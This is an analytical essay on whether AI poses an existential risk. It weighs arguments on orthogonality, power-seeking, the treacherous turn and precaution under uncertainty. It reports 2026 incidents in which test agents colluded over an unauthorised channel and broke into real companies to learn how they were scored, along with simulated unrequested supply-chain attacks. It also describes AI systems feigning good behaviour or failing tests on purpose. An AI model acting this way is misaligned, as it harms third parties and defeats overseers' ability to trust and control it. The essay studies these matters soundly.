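These failures were harmless because the systems could do little. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines people asking a superintelligent system to cure cancer as fast as possible. In his example, the system gives every living person tumours within weeks because that is the quickest way to test its drugs.

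People who fear such an outcome usually rely on two theses that Bostrom set out in 2012. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. A superintelligent system could have making paperclips as its only final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that many different final goals give an agent reasons to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation, keeping its present goals, improving its abilities and acquiring resources. The paperclip maker can't make paperclips after someone switches it off, and it can make more if it has more metal. People can switch it off, and they want the metal for other things, so it has reasons to get them out of the way even without any ill will toward them.

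*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people defend the orthogonality thesis as a claim about what is possible in theory, then use it as if it showed that hostile AI is likely. The claim about possibility shows only that intelligence alone doesn't guarantee that an AI will be kind. Whether the systems people build will have terrible goals depends on how developers train them, and the tomato agent is better evidence about that than any thesis about all possible minds.

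### Misuse and gradual loss of control

An AI that always obeys its owner can still be dangerous. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, describes how AI could speed up the invention of other technologies that threaten humanity and make them available to more people. AI could also give a few people enough power to impose a future that most others would consider catastrophic.

Critics answer that people don't use a dangerous technology just because it exists, and that weapons capable of killing everyone may stay out of reach even with fairly advanced AI. They add that anything that empowers people could help a tyrant. But dictators need soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse orders. AI, unlike most other sources of power, could replace them with obedient machines.

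People could also lose control without anyone seizing it. If AI makes better decisions than people do, a company that insists on human approval will lose customers to one that doesn't, and governments may face similar pressure from rival governments. Eventually AI might make most decisions, too fast for anyone to intervene. AI Impacts raises the objection that people already use software far better than themselves at many tasks without losing power to it. People also keep companies in check, even though companies are more competent than individuals, because customers can go elsewhere. This is reassuring if customers can tell when an AI serves them badly, but less so if they need another AI to find out.

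*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes "decisive" catastrophes, in which a very powerful AI suddenly destroys humanity or permanently cripples it, from "accumulative" ones. In the second kind, many smaller harms weaken the systems that society depends on, until a modest shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. For example, false information might erode trust in elections while cyberattacks damage the economy, leaving society too weak to survive a crisis it could otherwise have withstood.

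This route doesn't require superintelligence or an AI with goals, so someone who rejects both of Bostrom's theses could still accept it. The claim that society couldn't recover is harder to defend. Societies have recovered from plagues and world wars, and a collapse that people could eventually reverse would be terrible but not an existential catastrophe.

### Ten arguments and three routes

AI Impacts lists ten arguments that AI threatens humanity's existence, but warns that they often don't describe independent scenarios or use independent evidence. Grouping the arguments by how AI would cause harm shows how much they overlap.

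| Route | Arguments on the list |
|---|---|
| AI with unintended goals | Competent non-aligned agents; second species; powerful black boxes |
| Misuse | Human non-alignment; catastrophic tools |
| Gradual loss of control | Loss of control via inferiority; loss of control via speed; multi-agent dynamics |
| No particular route | Large impacts; expert opinion |

The "second species" argument is that humans dominate other animals because of their superior abilities, so AI with superior abilities would dominate humans. Critics reply that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but don't dominate them. The "black boxes" argument is that developers don't understand how their systems work internally, which makes bad results more likely. Both arguments support the fear that a capable AI with the wrong goals will take control, the first by analogy and the second by explaining why nobody might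 notice the goals in time. Someone who finds both convincing therefore has stronger reasons to fear one kind of disaster, not reasons to fear two different kinds.

The arguments in the last row add even less. The argument from large impacts is that AI will change a great deal and that large changes generally bring large risks, but this is also true of electricity. The argument from expert opinion is that median estimates of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment range from 0.4% to 5% across several expert groups. These experts presumably formed their opinions by thinking about the other arguments, so anyone who has already weighed those arguments risks counting them twice.

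The three routes are more distinct, but they aren't fully independent. Competition between companies or countries makes all of them more likely, since it encourages people to skip safety tests, sell to dubious customers and hand over decisions to AI. But making one route less likely can make another more likely. For example, an AI that does whatever its user says is less likely to turn against that user, but also more useful to a terrorist.

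### Possible danger and near-certain danger

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, had held the title of Director of Research at the Singularity Institute. In 2010 he explained on the website of IEET why he rejected what he called the institute's "Scary Idea", that anyone who builds advanced AI without some kind of proof that it is safe will very probably end the human race. He had found no clear argument for it, so he put one together from what its supporters said:

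- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans.
- Human values are so fragile that an AI with roughly human values would soon drift away from them.
- Once AI reaches a certain level, an intelligence explosion is fairly likely, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
- Unless its design is provably friendly, the result will probably be an AI that doesn't respect humans' right to exist.

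Goertzel found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible but doubted the rest. Human values have changed over time and taken many forms, which suggested to him that they are fairly robust. He thought an intelligence explosion was possible, but very unlikely before an AI had obviously shown the general intelligence of a very clever human, and he expected progress towards that point to be gradual. He mainly objected that the institute's supporters had shown that something frightening was possible and then treated it as likely.

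This is a good objection to anyone who claims that disaster is nearly certain. Some of Goertzel's readers depended on that claim when they told him that continuing his AI project was equivalent to killing everyone. The danger premise is much weaker, and Goertzel came close to accepting it. He agreed that AI could wipe out humanity in the worst case, but was considerably more worried that "nasty humans" would use early systems for massive destruction.

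He also wanted research, and proposed that people build early systems such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, study their ethics as well as their intelligence, and then decide together whether to go further or pause. He considered this more useful than trying to prove mathematically that an AI is safe, which he doubted anyone could do for a practical system. Much of his proposal would count as AI safety research. He opposed delaying AI in the meantime, because he thought it would cure diseases and that people would die because of the wait. That objection applies to a halt in development, and someone who argues only for research can accept it.

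### Does the argument use two kinds of intelligence?

A more ambitious objection is that the argument for danger is invalid. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) reduce the argument to the orthogonality thesis and the premise that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. They believe both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

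In the orthogonality thesis, intelligence is instrumental, meaning that it is skill at finding ways to achieve a given goal. A chess program has superhuman skill of this kind, but it threatens no one because it has no information about anything beyond the board. To become a threat, it would have to realise that it could win more games by seizing power stations or killing its opponents. Müller and Cannon think this requires general intelligence of the human kind, which includes the ability to step back from a task and ask what matters. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may decide to lose, because the point of the game is for both to enjoy it. An AI that can step back far enough to think of seizing power stations should also be able to ask whether winning at chess is worth it.

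Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary system that is superhuman at the board game Go. Believers in the danger expect it to think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", but not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". They see no reason why the system should be capable of the first thought but not the second.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a superintelligent system could think both thoughts without having to accept both, just as it could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese and use its intelligence to conclude that it isn't. If "important" means important to the system's own goal, nothing is more important than winning at Go. If it refers to human suffering, the system may agree that killing everyone would cause a lot of suffering but not care.

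Häggström also explains why reflection might leave a goal unchanged. Suppose that a paperclip maker considers whether to protect ecosystems instead. It can only compare the two goals by the number of paperclips each would lead to, and since switching would usually lead to fewer, it doesn't switch. It would switch only in unusual cases where doing so led to more paperclips. For example, a more powerful AI might threaten to destroy it unless it changes its goal, and promise to maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it obeys.

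*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a colleague, challenges this part of the reply by arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If so, an AI might change its goals without being irrational. But that wouldn't make it safe, because there is no obvious reason for its new goals to be less harmful than its old ones, and a system that was harmless in testing might become harmful later.

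Müller and Cannon rely heavily on the fact that people reflect on their goals and sometimes change them. But people have many goals, and usually reconsider one because it conflicts with another. A man may give up his career because he misses his children, which he could hardly do if he had only ever cared about his career. An AI that cares about only one thing would have no such conflict. An AI trained on human writing may well have several goals, so Müller and Cannon's hope isn't foolish, but intelligence alone doesn't guarantee that an AI will reconsider its goals.

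The hope would have a stronger basis if three further claims were true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that any agent who knows them will act on them. Häggström calls these claims together the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and admits that, if true, they would defeat most of his reply. He is sceptical, and all three are controversial among philosophers. Even if they are true, humanity might not survive. If morality requires as much pleasure as possible, a superintelligent system could conclude that it should turn human bodies into something that produces more pleasure per kilogram.

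Suppose, though, that the moral truths would protect us. Someone who otherwise puts the risk at 10%, and thinks there is a 40% chance that the Tall Order holds, should lower the risk to

0.6 × 10% = 6%

That is a substantial reduction, but the danger remains credible. Müller and Cannon don't claim otherwise. They warn that highly capable instrumental AI could cause very great damage through bad design or misuse, and they acknowledge that they may be mistaken about superintelligence. They conclude that existential risk from AI is "worth investigating" because the loss would be so large. Although they criticize the danger premise, they thus endorse something close to the bridging principle without giving any estimates.

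### How strong is the pull towards power?

An AI could have the wrong goals, keep them forever, and still be no threat if it had little reason to seek power. The usual argument that it would have reason to seek power starts from the fact that power is useful for almost any goal. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow points out that people often don't pursue things that would be useful to them. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his aims, but he is very unlikely to try to become one because of the time it would take and the chance of failure.

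Gallow disputes the idea that a superintelligent system would always seek power because doing so would have such small drawbacks for it. A drawback is something an agent doesn't want, Gallow argues, so nobody can say how small the drawbacks would be without knowing what the system wants. If its only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to improve its own mind or hoard resources would delay the milk.

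To test how far instrumental convergence holds, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He represents her desires as a function that gives each possible world a number, which is higher the better the world satisfies them, and assumes that she chooses the act with the highest expected utility. He first proves that if two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour one act and infinitely many favour the other. So there is nothing on Bostrom's list that every possible agent would pursue, and the question is how likely Sia is to pursue each item.

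Gallow finds that Sia's choices would be biased towards leaving less to chance, keeping her present desires, and having more choices later. To see how the last bias can arise, suppose one corridor leads to a single room and another leads to three, and Sia's ranking of the four rooms is random. Her favourite room is down the second corridor three times out of four, so even without knowing her taste in rooms, we can predict that she will probably go that way.

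But having more choices doesn't necessarily mean having power over people, since the three rooms might contain only different brands of tea. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources, although these may coincide with keeping more choices open in particular decisions. He also uses "bias" in a very weak sense. If Sia has ten options, she is biased towards any option that she has more than a 10% chance of choosing, even if she will probably choose something else. He concludes that these results at best weakly support Bostrom's claim that superintelligence would lead to existential catastrophe by default.

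Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, argues that power is to some extent a convergent goal, but that this may have little predictive value because it isn't always possible to rank an agent's options by how much power they give. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that such arguments need an account of what it means to promote a goal.

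Thorstad asks how much power an AI would want. Most people want some money, but few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. An AI would have to want a great deal of power to be willing to disempower humanity for it. Cappelen and colleagues make a similar point about countries, which seek power without obliterating every rival, perhaps because they care at least a little about their rivals' people.

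Evidence that AI systems are misaligned, meaning that they have goals people didn't intend, isn't enough to show that they're dangerous. A system that cared slightly too much about whether people drink green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to worry about it. Thorstad says that no system known to have learned the wrong goal is nearly as misaligned as it would have to be to cause a catastrophe, and that many of these systems are very simple. When he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was far from the best available, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave the right moral reasons.

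That answer shows that current systems, unlike the literal-minded genius in Russell's story, usually understand what people mean. It is much weaker evidence about how they will behave, because a fraudster can also explain why fraud is wrong.

Gallow's assumption about random desires also limits his results, because developers train systems to complete long and difficult tasks rather than picking their desires at random. This training may favour systems that overcome obstacles, including those that people put there. It could equally produce systems that mostly want what their developers want. Gallow acknowledges this possibility but sets it aside, and he concludes that understanding the danger requires careful empirical work.

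Both philosophers are responding to stronger claims than the danger premise. Bostrom claimed that catastrophe is the default outcome, and Thorstad disputes the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably seek catastrophic amounts of power. A catastrophe could be credible even if both claims are false, because developers may build thousands of different systems and one bad system might be enough to cause one. Anyone who relies on this argument must still answer Dung's point that other systems might restrain the bad one.

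### Can anyone test the premise?

Nobody should test whether advanced AI is dangerous by building a superintelligent system and seeing what happens. Researchers could use a simplified model instead, as they do for epidemics. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, ask what such a model would have to contain.

"Extinction Risks from AI: Invisible to Science?" starts from Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The paper considers an extreme version, the hypothesis that virtually any goal, if an AI pursues it far enough, results in human extinction. It takes no position on whether this is true, but compares the question to a dispute about whether a rocket will miss the moon because the moon moves. A model in which the moon stays still can't settle that dispute, however accurate it is in other ways.

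The main argument for their hypothesis is that people can't specify their values perfectly, that an AI with a slightly wrong goal will have reasons to take the world apart for resources, and that a powerful enough AI will get around any restriction. A model that can test this argument must therefore meet several conditions:

- It can't treat the things people care about as simple labels. A model in which the AI chooses between a button marked "help" and a button marked "harm" would be useless.
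- The AI must be able to change or dismantle almost anything.
- Some outcomes must represent human extinction.
- There must be at least one way around the restrictions, such as persuading other agents, making copies of itself, disabling the restraints, or using some fact that its designers didn't know.

To prove anything with the model, experts must also be able to work out the AI's best strategy. They can do this for simple games, which leave out most of what matters, but not for the real world. Kovarik and colleagues suspect that any model that meets the other conditions will be too complicated to solve. If so, current science may be unable to detect the risk even if it is real.

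Toy models, including those in which AI behaves well and those used to prove theorems about power-seeking, are poor evidence of whether advanced AI would be dangerous. But Kovarik and colleagues allow that researchers might divide the question into smaller ones that they can study separately. For instance, researchers can test whether AI systems exploit flaws in their rewards or break out of the limits people set.

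Even in these tests, a system may behave well only because someone is watching. Bostrom calls this the "treacherous turn". An AI with hostile goals would have reasons to act friendly, or to fail some tests on purpose, until it was too powerful to stop.

In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, Danaher compares people who believe advanced AI would be dangerous to sceptical theists, because both say that people can't judge a far superior mind by how things seem. Many atheists argue that some suffering, such as that of a deer dying alone in a forest fire, seems to serve no purpose, so it probably serves none, and a good God would not allow it. Sceptical theists reply that God may have reasons beyond human understanding. Their critics object that if any suffering might serve a hidden purpose, a person who finds an injured child in the woods can't know whether it would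 be better to help.

Danaher sees two possible lessons for AI. One is that the treacherous turn is absurd, because it implies that IBM's Watson, a computer that won a quiz show, might already be a superintelligence biding its time. On this view, it resembles the philosopher David Hume's doubt about whether the sun will rise tomorrow, which everyone rightly ignores in daily life. The other lesson is that the treacherous turn is a serious possibility, in which case people should be even more worried than Bostrom and should stop AI research. Danaher doesn't choose between them. He says that people in the debate must decide how plausible a scenario has to be before they take it seriously.

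A small calculation suggests that neither lesson follows. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system is dangerous. A safe system never misbehaves in a test, while a dangerous one gives itself away 30% of the time. If the system passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to

(0.1 × 0.7) ÷ (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9) ≈ 7.2%

After ten such tests without misbehaviour, the chance that the system is dangerous is about 0.3%, provided that each test is an independent opportunity for it to misbehave. If a dangerous system misbehaves in only 1% of tests, passing one lowers the chance from 10% to 9.9%. If it never misbehaves in tests, passing is no evidence of safety. Good behaviour is therefore stronger evidence of safety the more often dangerous systems fail to hide. Anyone who would treat bad behaviour in a test as evidence of danger must also treat good behaviour as at least slight evidence of safety.

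Evidence can count against the claim that advanced AI would be dangerous, unless its defenders insist that AI systems would hide hostile plans perfectly. That is implausible because current systems make too many mistakes, and systems presumably become capable of hostile plans before they can hide them perfectly. The claim would become much less credible if researchers studied successive generations of AI, examined both their internal workings and their behaviour, and never caught a system acting against its instructions. However, researchers have already caught systems doing this.

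### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, when many of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR reviewed the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents were supposed to work in isolation but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

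This is the tomato agent's failure on a much larger scale. The agents were apparently trying to score well, and they broke into a real company to learn more about their score. The break-in is also an example of instrumental convergence, since access to somebody else's computers was useful for a goal unrelated to harming anyone. The attack ended on July 13, and OpenAI discovered only on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out.

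Anthropic disclosed failures of its own at the end of that month. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reported that three of the company's models had broken into three real organisations during evaluations dating back to April. One model made a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. The people who misconfigured the evaluations were partly to blame. Both companies were testing hacking skills, so these incidents are weaker evidence of how AI behaves when given everyday tasks.

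The UK AI Security Institute has studied such behaviour in a full simulation, where no real organisation could be harmed. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026), the institute tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment by tampering with software they relied on. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs. One comparison can't show that more capable models generally behave worse, but it doesn't support the hope that the problem will disappear as models become more intelligent.

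These cases are good evidence that capable AI systems sometimes take harmful actions that nobody authorised, and that many can do so together. None of the cases was an attempt at takeover. An interest in how a test is scored is a much narrower aim than the lasting control over humanity that Thorstad says a catastrophe would require. The cases therefore support the first steps of the argument (that developers produce systems with unintended goals, and that such systems may ignore limits) much more than the last step.

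Developers' own risk ratings mostly concern misuse. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI placed a model at its "Critical" level for cyber capabilities for the first time, about seven months after it first treated one as "High". Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) says that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that it had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. Companies that rate their own products have a conflict of interest, but a developer trying to reassure customers would be unlikely to choose a "Critical" rating.

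A capability rating measures what a model could do for an attacker, but not what it might do uninvited. In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its plan for an October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Astra's successor, because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

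## How likely must a catastrophe be before it calls for action?

People routinely ignore small risks to their own lives, such as the risk of crossing a road. Few would so readily ignore a risk to everyone alive, and the bridging principle relies on this difference. The principle calls for research once a catastrophe is credible, but doesn't specify how credible it has to be. If the catastrophe must be more likely than not, most expert estimates of the risk from AI are too low to justify research, but if it only has to be imaginable, the principle requires endless research.

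### A lower bar for worse disasters

In safety engineering, the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. The philosopher Price (2024) sets out this rule in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, a response to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and deal with the harm AI does today. Price saw no reason not to do both, and thought the editors had overlooked the rule.

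His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Six months before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, warned their managers that the seals could fail and kill people. The evening before the launch in January 1986, they argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. The managers agreed at first, but overruled the engineers after a NASA official said he was "appalled" by the advice. The seals failed, and all seven crew members died.

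NASA's managers told the inquiry that they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. At that rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 274 years and expected to lose one. The physicist Richard Feynman asked NASA's engineers, who put the risk at about 1 in 100. The shuttles flew 135 missions and two ended in disaster, a rate of about 1 in 68.

Since AI might threaten eight billion people rather than a group of seven, Price looks for a stricter standard and suggests commercial aviation's accident rate. There are about 100,000 flights a day, and he assumes three serious accidents a year, or roughly one per 10 million flights. He offers this as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from AI that could wipe out humanity.

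The comparison is loose, because aviation has an obvious unit (the flight) and AI doesn't. If the limit applied to each new AI system and companies released 1,000 systems a year, the total risk would be about 1 in 10,000 per year, or 1% per century. Price also uses the same figure for the risk people should accept and the risk they should take seriously, though these can be very different. For example, an airline will investigate a strange noise in one engine without grounding its whole fleet.

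For research, only the second kind of limit matters, and the estimates for AI are far above it. Among the expert groups mentioned earlier, the lowest median estimate of extinction or similar disempowerment was 0.4%, which is 40,000 times Price's figure. Even if those experts overstate the risk a thousandfold, it is 1 in 250,000, still 40 times Price's figure.

Price answers the charge of Pascal's mugging in the same way. He admits that if tiny probabilities matter, a large enough threat might lead people to prohibit almost anything, and that in practice they have to rely on the expertise of whoever raises the alarm. But he thinks the charge doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. This reply is good only if some evidence supports the claims, since a mugger can claim a probability of 5% as easily as one in a quadrillion. The people worried about AI can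 at least point to agents that broke into a real company during a test.

Price concludes that the burden of proof is heavier for people who want to set the risk aside. They have to be almost certain they are right, while people who want others to take the risk seriously need much less certainty. He borrows the reasoning from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms treat many people for suspected heart attacks that turn out to be false alarms, because sending home someone who is having one could kill them. Criminal courts put the heavier burden on the prosecution because they consider it so bad to convict an innocent person.

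However, the size of the difference depends on how people respond to an alarm. Doctors will keep a patient overnight on slight evidence, but they would need more to open the patient's chest. If people responded to a false alarm about AI with research, they would waste researchers' time. If they stopped building AI, the loss would be far greater. Price's unequal burden is therefore a much better argument for research than for a halt.

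### Is this expected utility in another form?

Suppose that a disaster with probability p would cause a loss L, and that a precaution costing C would certainly prevent it. Under expected utility theory, the precaution is worthwhile if

p × L > C

or, in other words, if p is greater than C/L. If the disaster would be ten times worse, the probability that justifies the precaution is ten times lower. Price's rule looks like this formula put into words.

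But Price's rule requires only that the limit fall as the harm grows, which is less than the formula requires. A safety inspector could follow his rule with a list of fixed limits, such as 1 in 1,000 for a broken leg, 1 in 100,000 for a death and 1 in 10 million for anything worse. The formula is much stricter. NASA's target of 1 in 100,000 implied an average of 0.00007 deaths per launch. To keep the average that low with eight billion lives at stake, the risk would have to be about 1 in 114 trillion. Price's limit of 1 in 10 million allows an average of 800 deaths. He calls it an upper limit, so he doesn't contradict the formula, but he never uses the formula either.

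People who reject maximising expected utility can therefore accept the rule. One of them is the philosopher Lara Buchak, who argues in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (2019) that a rational person may give bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would, so long as good outcomes still count for something. In her example, a person chooses between music school and law school. Success as a musician has a utility of 10 and a probability of 10%, success as a lawyer has a utility of 1 and a probability of 99%, and failure at either has a utility of 0. Music school has the higher expected utility, at 1 against 0.99. But a cautious person might square the probability of success before multiplying it by the utility. Music school then scores 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 and law school scores about 0.98, so the cautious person chooses law school.

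The same person would treat a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe as if it were about 1 in 500, since 0.999² is about 0.998. Buchak adds that if you choose for other people and don't know how cautious they are, you should assume they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. She has climate policy and future generations in mind, but AI developers also take risks on behalf of people they have never met. A case for safety research built on her theory would pass the strong test but fail the middle one, because the theory still requires utilities and probabilities.

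Price appeals to responsibility. People blame a driver who speeds past a school even if he hits no one, and they expect anyone whose mistakes could be terrible to think about them beforehand. A defender of expected utility could answer that they blame the driver only because the expected harm is high. That may be right, but people blamed recklessness long before anyone stated the theory, and would presumably continue to do so if philosophers refuted it. The rule passes the strong test. It also passes the middle one when the risk is so far above any sensible limit that nobody has to calculate anything.

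### When a reassuring argument may be wrong

Price wants people who dismiss a risk to ask how likely they are to be mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how much this can matter. Suppose scientists calculate that the chance of some catastrophe is one in a billion. They have really calculated the chance on the assumption that their argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. Then

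P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Say there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and that if it is, the chance of catastrophe is 1%. The result is

0.000000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

or 1 in 10,000, which is 100,000 times the scientists' figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake, so the scientists would achieve little by refining their estimate to one in a trillion. The total would still be 1 in 10,000.

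Ord and colleagues use 1 in 1,000 for both of the uncertain probabilities in their example, which raises a risk of one in a billion to just over one in a million. They think 1 in 1,000 may be too low for the chance of a flaw. According to one statistical estimate, journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in the top journals. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1% to 2% of cases, even though they know a mistake can kill. In 1954 the designers of an American nuclear bomb ignored what one form of lithium would do, so the explosion was 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they expected, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

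Before the RHIC particle collider opened, some people worried that it might create "strange matter", which would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. One analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year, but its argument took about 30 steps. If the chance of an error at each step was only 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, far greater than the risk being estimated.

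The safety case did have a flaw. It relied partly on the Earth and Moon having survived billions of years of natural particle collisions. But even if such collisions could destroy planets, anyone considering the question would be living on a planet that had been lucky. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out five years after the collider started running. They corrected the flaw and put the risk below one in a trillion per year. The experts had therefore missed something important, although the collider was apparently safe.

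The next dispute was about whether the Large Hadron Collider, at CERN near Geneva, could create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, but no human reasoning is that reliable. Ord and colleagues suppose, for illustration, that people would accept 1,000 expected deaths for the sake of the experiment, and that the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. With 6.5 billion people then alive, the chance of disaster if the argument was flawed would have to be below about 0.15% to stay within that limit. They thought nobody could claim this without further argument.

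They did praise the physicists for using several arguments, each of which would work if the previous one failed. Black holes of this kind should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep their electric charge, and charged ones would already have done visible damage to ordinary bodies struck by cosmic rays. If they could lose their charge, any that could destroy the Earth quickly would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument has a 1% chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in a million.

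The hard part of this method is deciding how likely the catastrophe is if the argument is flawed. If someone offers you a proof that his cat won't start a world war and you find a mistake in it, you have no more reason to fear the cat than before. A bad argument for safety isn't evidence of danger, so you have to judge the risk from whatever else you know. For AI, that includes the reasons for concern in the previous section, so a flaw in a reassuring argument matters much more than it does for the cat.

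Van Rooij's theorem was meant to rule out human-like AI in the coming decades, but Guerzhoy found a flaw in the proof. Even before then, a reader who was 90% sure the proof was sound, and who thought human-like AI had a 20% chance of arriving in that period if it wasn't, should have put the overall chance at about 2%.

Correcting for the chance that one's reasoning is flawed hardly changes a moderate estimate. Someone who puts the risk at 5%, and allows a 1% chance that her reasoning is worthless, ends up somewhere between 4.95% and 5.95%. The correction also lowers extremely pessimistic estimates. Someone who is 99.9% sure of catastrophe, but sees a 5% chance that her argument is flawed and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it is, should be about 95% sure.

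Ord and colleagues apply the method to their own argument. A reader who thinks there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that people should take such estimates at face value should still raise an estimate of one in a billion to about one in 10 million.

### Rules that need no probability

All of this requires at least a rough probability, and some people doubt that anyone has one for AI. In the 1920s the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can assign probabilities to outcomes, from uncertainty, where they can't. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the law professor Sunstein (2024) repeats the social theorist Jon Elster's example of a political scientist who could name a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, though nobody would act on that number. Sunstein sees no basis for choosing among 10%, 20%, 40% and 60% as the chance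 that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years.

One response to uncertainty is maximin, the rule the homeowner could use to insure her house without knowing the chance of a fire. It often gives bad advice, so Gardiner (2010), in *Ethics and climate change*, restricts it to cases that meet three conditions, which he takes from the philosopher John Rawls:

- People have no reliable information about the probabilities.
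- They care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the precaution secures.
- Without the precaution, they face an outcome they can't accept.

Sunstein quotes Gardiner's example of a choice between two options. In the first, you either receive $100 or get shot. In the second, you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the probabilities, it would be foolhardy to risk your life for an extra $50. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic.

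AI meets the third condition, since hardly anyone finds extinction acceptable. It arguably meets the first too, though not perfectly, given how much the forecasts differ. Sunstein thinks complete uncertainty is rare, because people can often say that a probability lies between, for example, 1% and 5%, even if they can't say where. He also finds Gardiner's extra requirement odd, because anyone who dismisses a threat as unrealistic has already judged it improbable. The principle therefore still requires a rough judgement about probability, as does the word "credible" in the bridging principle.

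The second condition is the hardest to meet. Sunstein says that eliminating the worst cases from AI would mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Gardiner answers this kind of objection for climate change by arguing that a loss can be enormous in dollars and still not matter much. If people could avoid catastrophe and guarantee everyone a decent life by getting their luxury goods two years later, they should accept the delay whatever the goods are worth. This argument would work for AI if AI offered only luxuries, such as better video games. But if AI would cure a cancer, people would die during a two-year delay. A halt to AI development therefore fails the condition unless its supporters can show that such cures are unlikely or would come anyway.

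Research comes much closer to meeting it, because studying how to make AI safe doesn't require anyone to give up a cure. It does require salaries, computing power and the time of talented people who might have done other work. Sunstein objects that the principle is trivial when precautions cost this little, since people should obviously pay $1 to remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe. But someone who only wants to show that some research is justified can agree with him.

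A more serious problem is that maximin gives no reason to do the research. The research may fail, so the worst outcome is extinction with or without it. The homeowner's insurance improved her worst case, but a smoke alarm would not, because her house could still burn down and she would also have lost the $20 the alarm cost. If she compared only worst cases, she would never buy one. Most safety measures are like the alarm, since they make a disaster less likely without ruling it out. The only precaution that would improve the worst case for AI is a permanent ban that everyone obeyed, which would mean giving up everything people hope to gain from AI.

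*There is no core to precaution*, a 2009 reply to Gardiner, argues that a handful of practices from navigation match people's intuitions about precaution better than his principle does. A ship's crew might post a lookout, slow down in fog and keep clear of uncharted rocks. Nobody thinks these practices are pointless, even though they don't guarantee that the ship won't sink.

The principle needs a supplement, such as a rule that if two options have the same terrible worst outcome, you should choose the one that makes it less likely, provided that the extra cost is small compared with the loss. To apply this rule, you have to believe that research would lower the risk, but you don't need to know by how much. The rule is no longer maximin, but it resembles Sunstein's recommendation to ask how bad the worst case is compared with the other outcomes, and what people would lose by guarding against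 it. Suppose a new technology might bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million. Under maximin, regulators would ban it, but Sunstein thinks they might reasonably allow it, because $10 million is a small loss for a country. If the worst case were extinction and the precaution cost $10 million, the same comparison would favour the precaution. Sunstein calls this approach a crude cost-benefit analysis without probabilities, and it passes the middle test.

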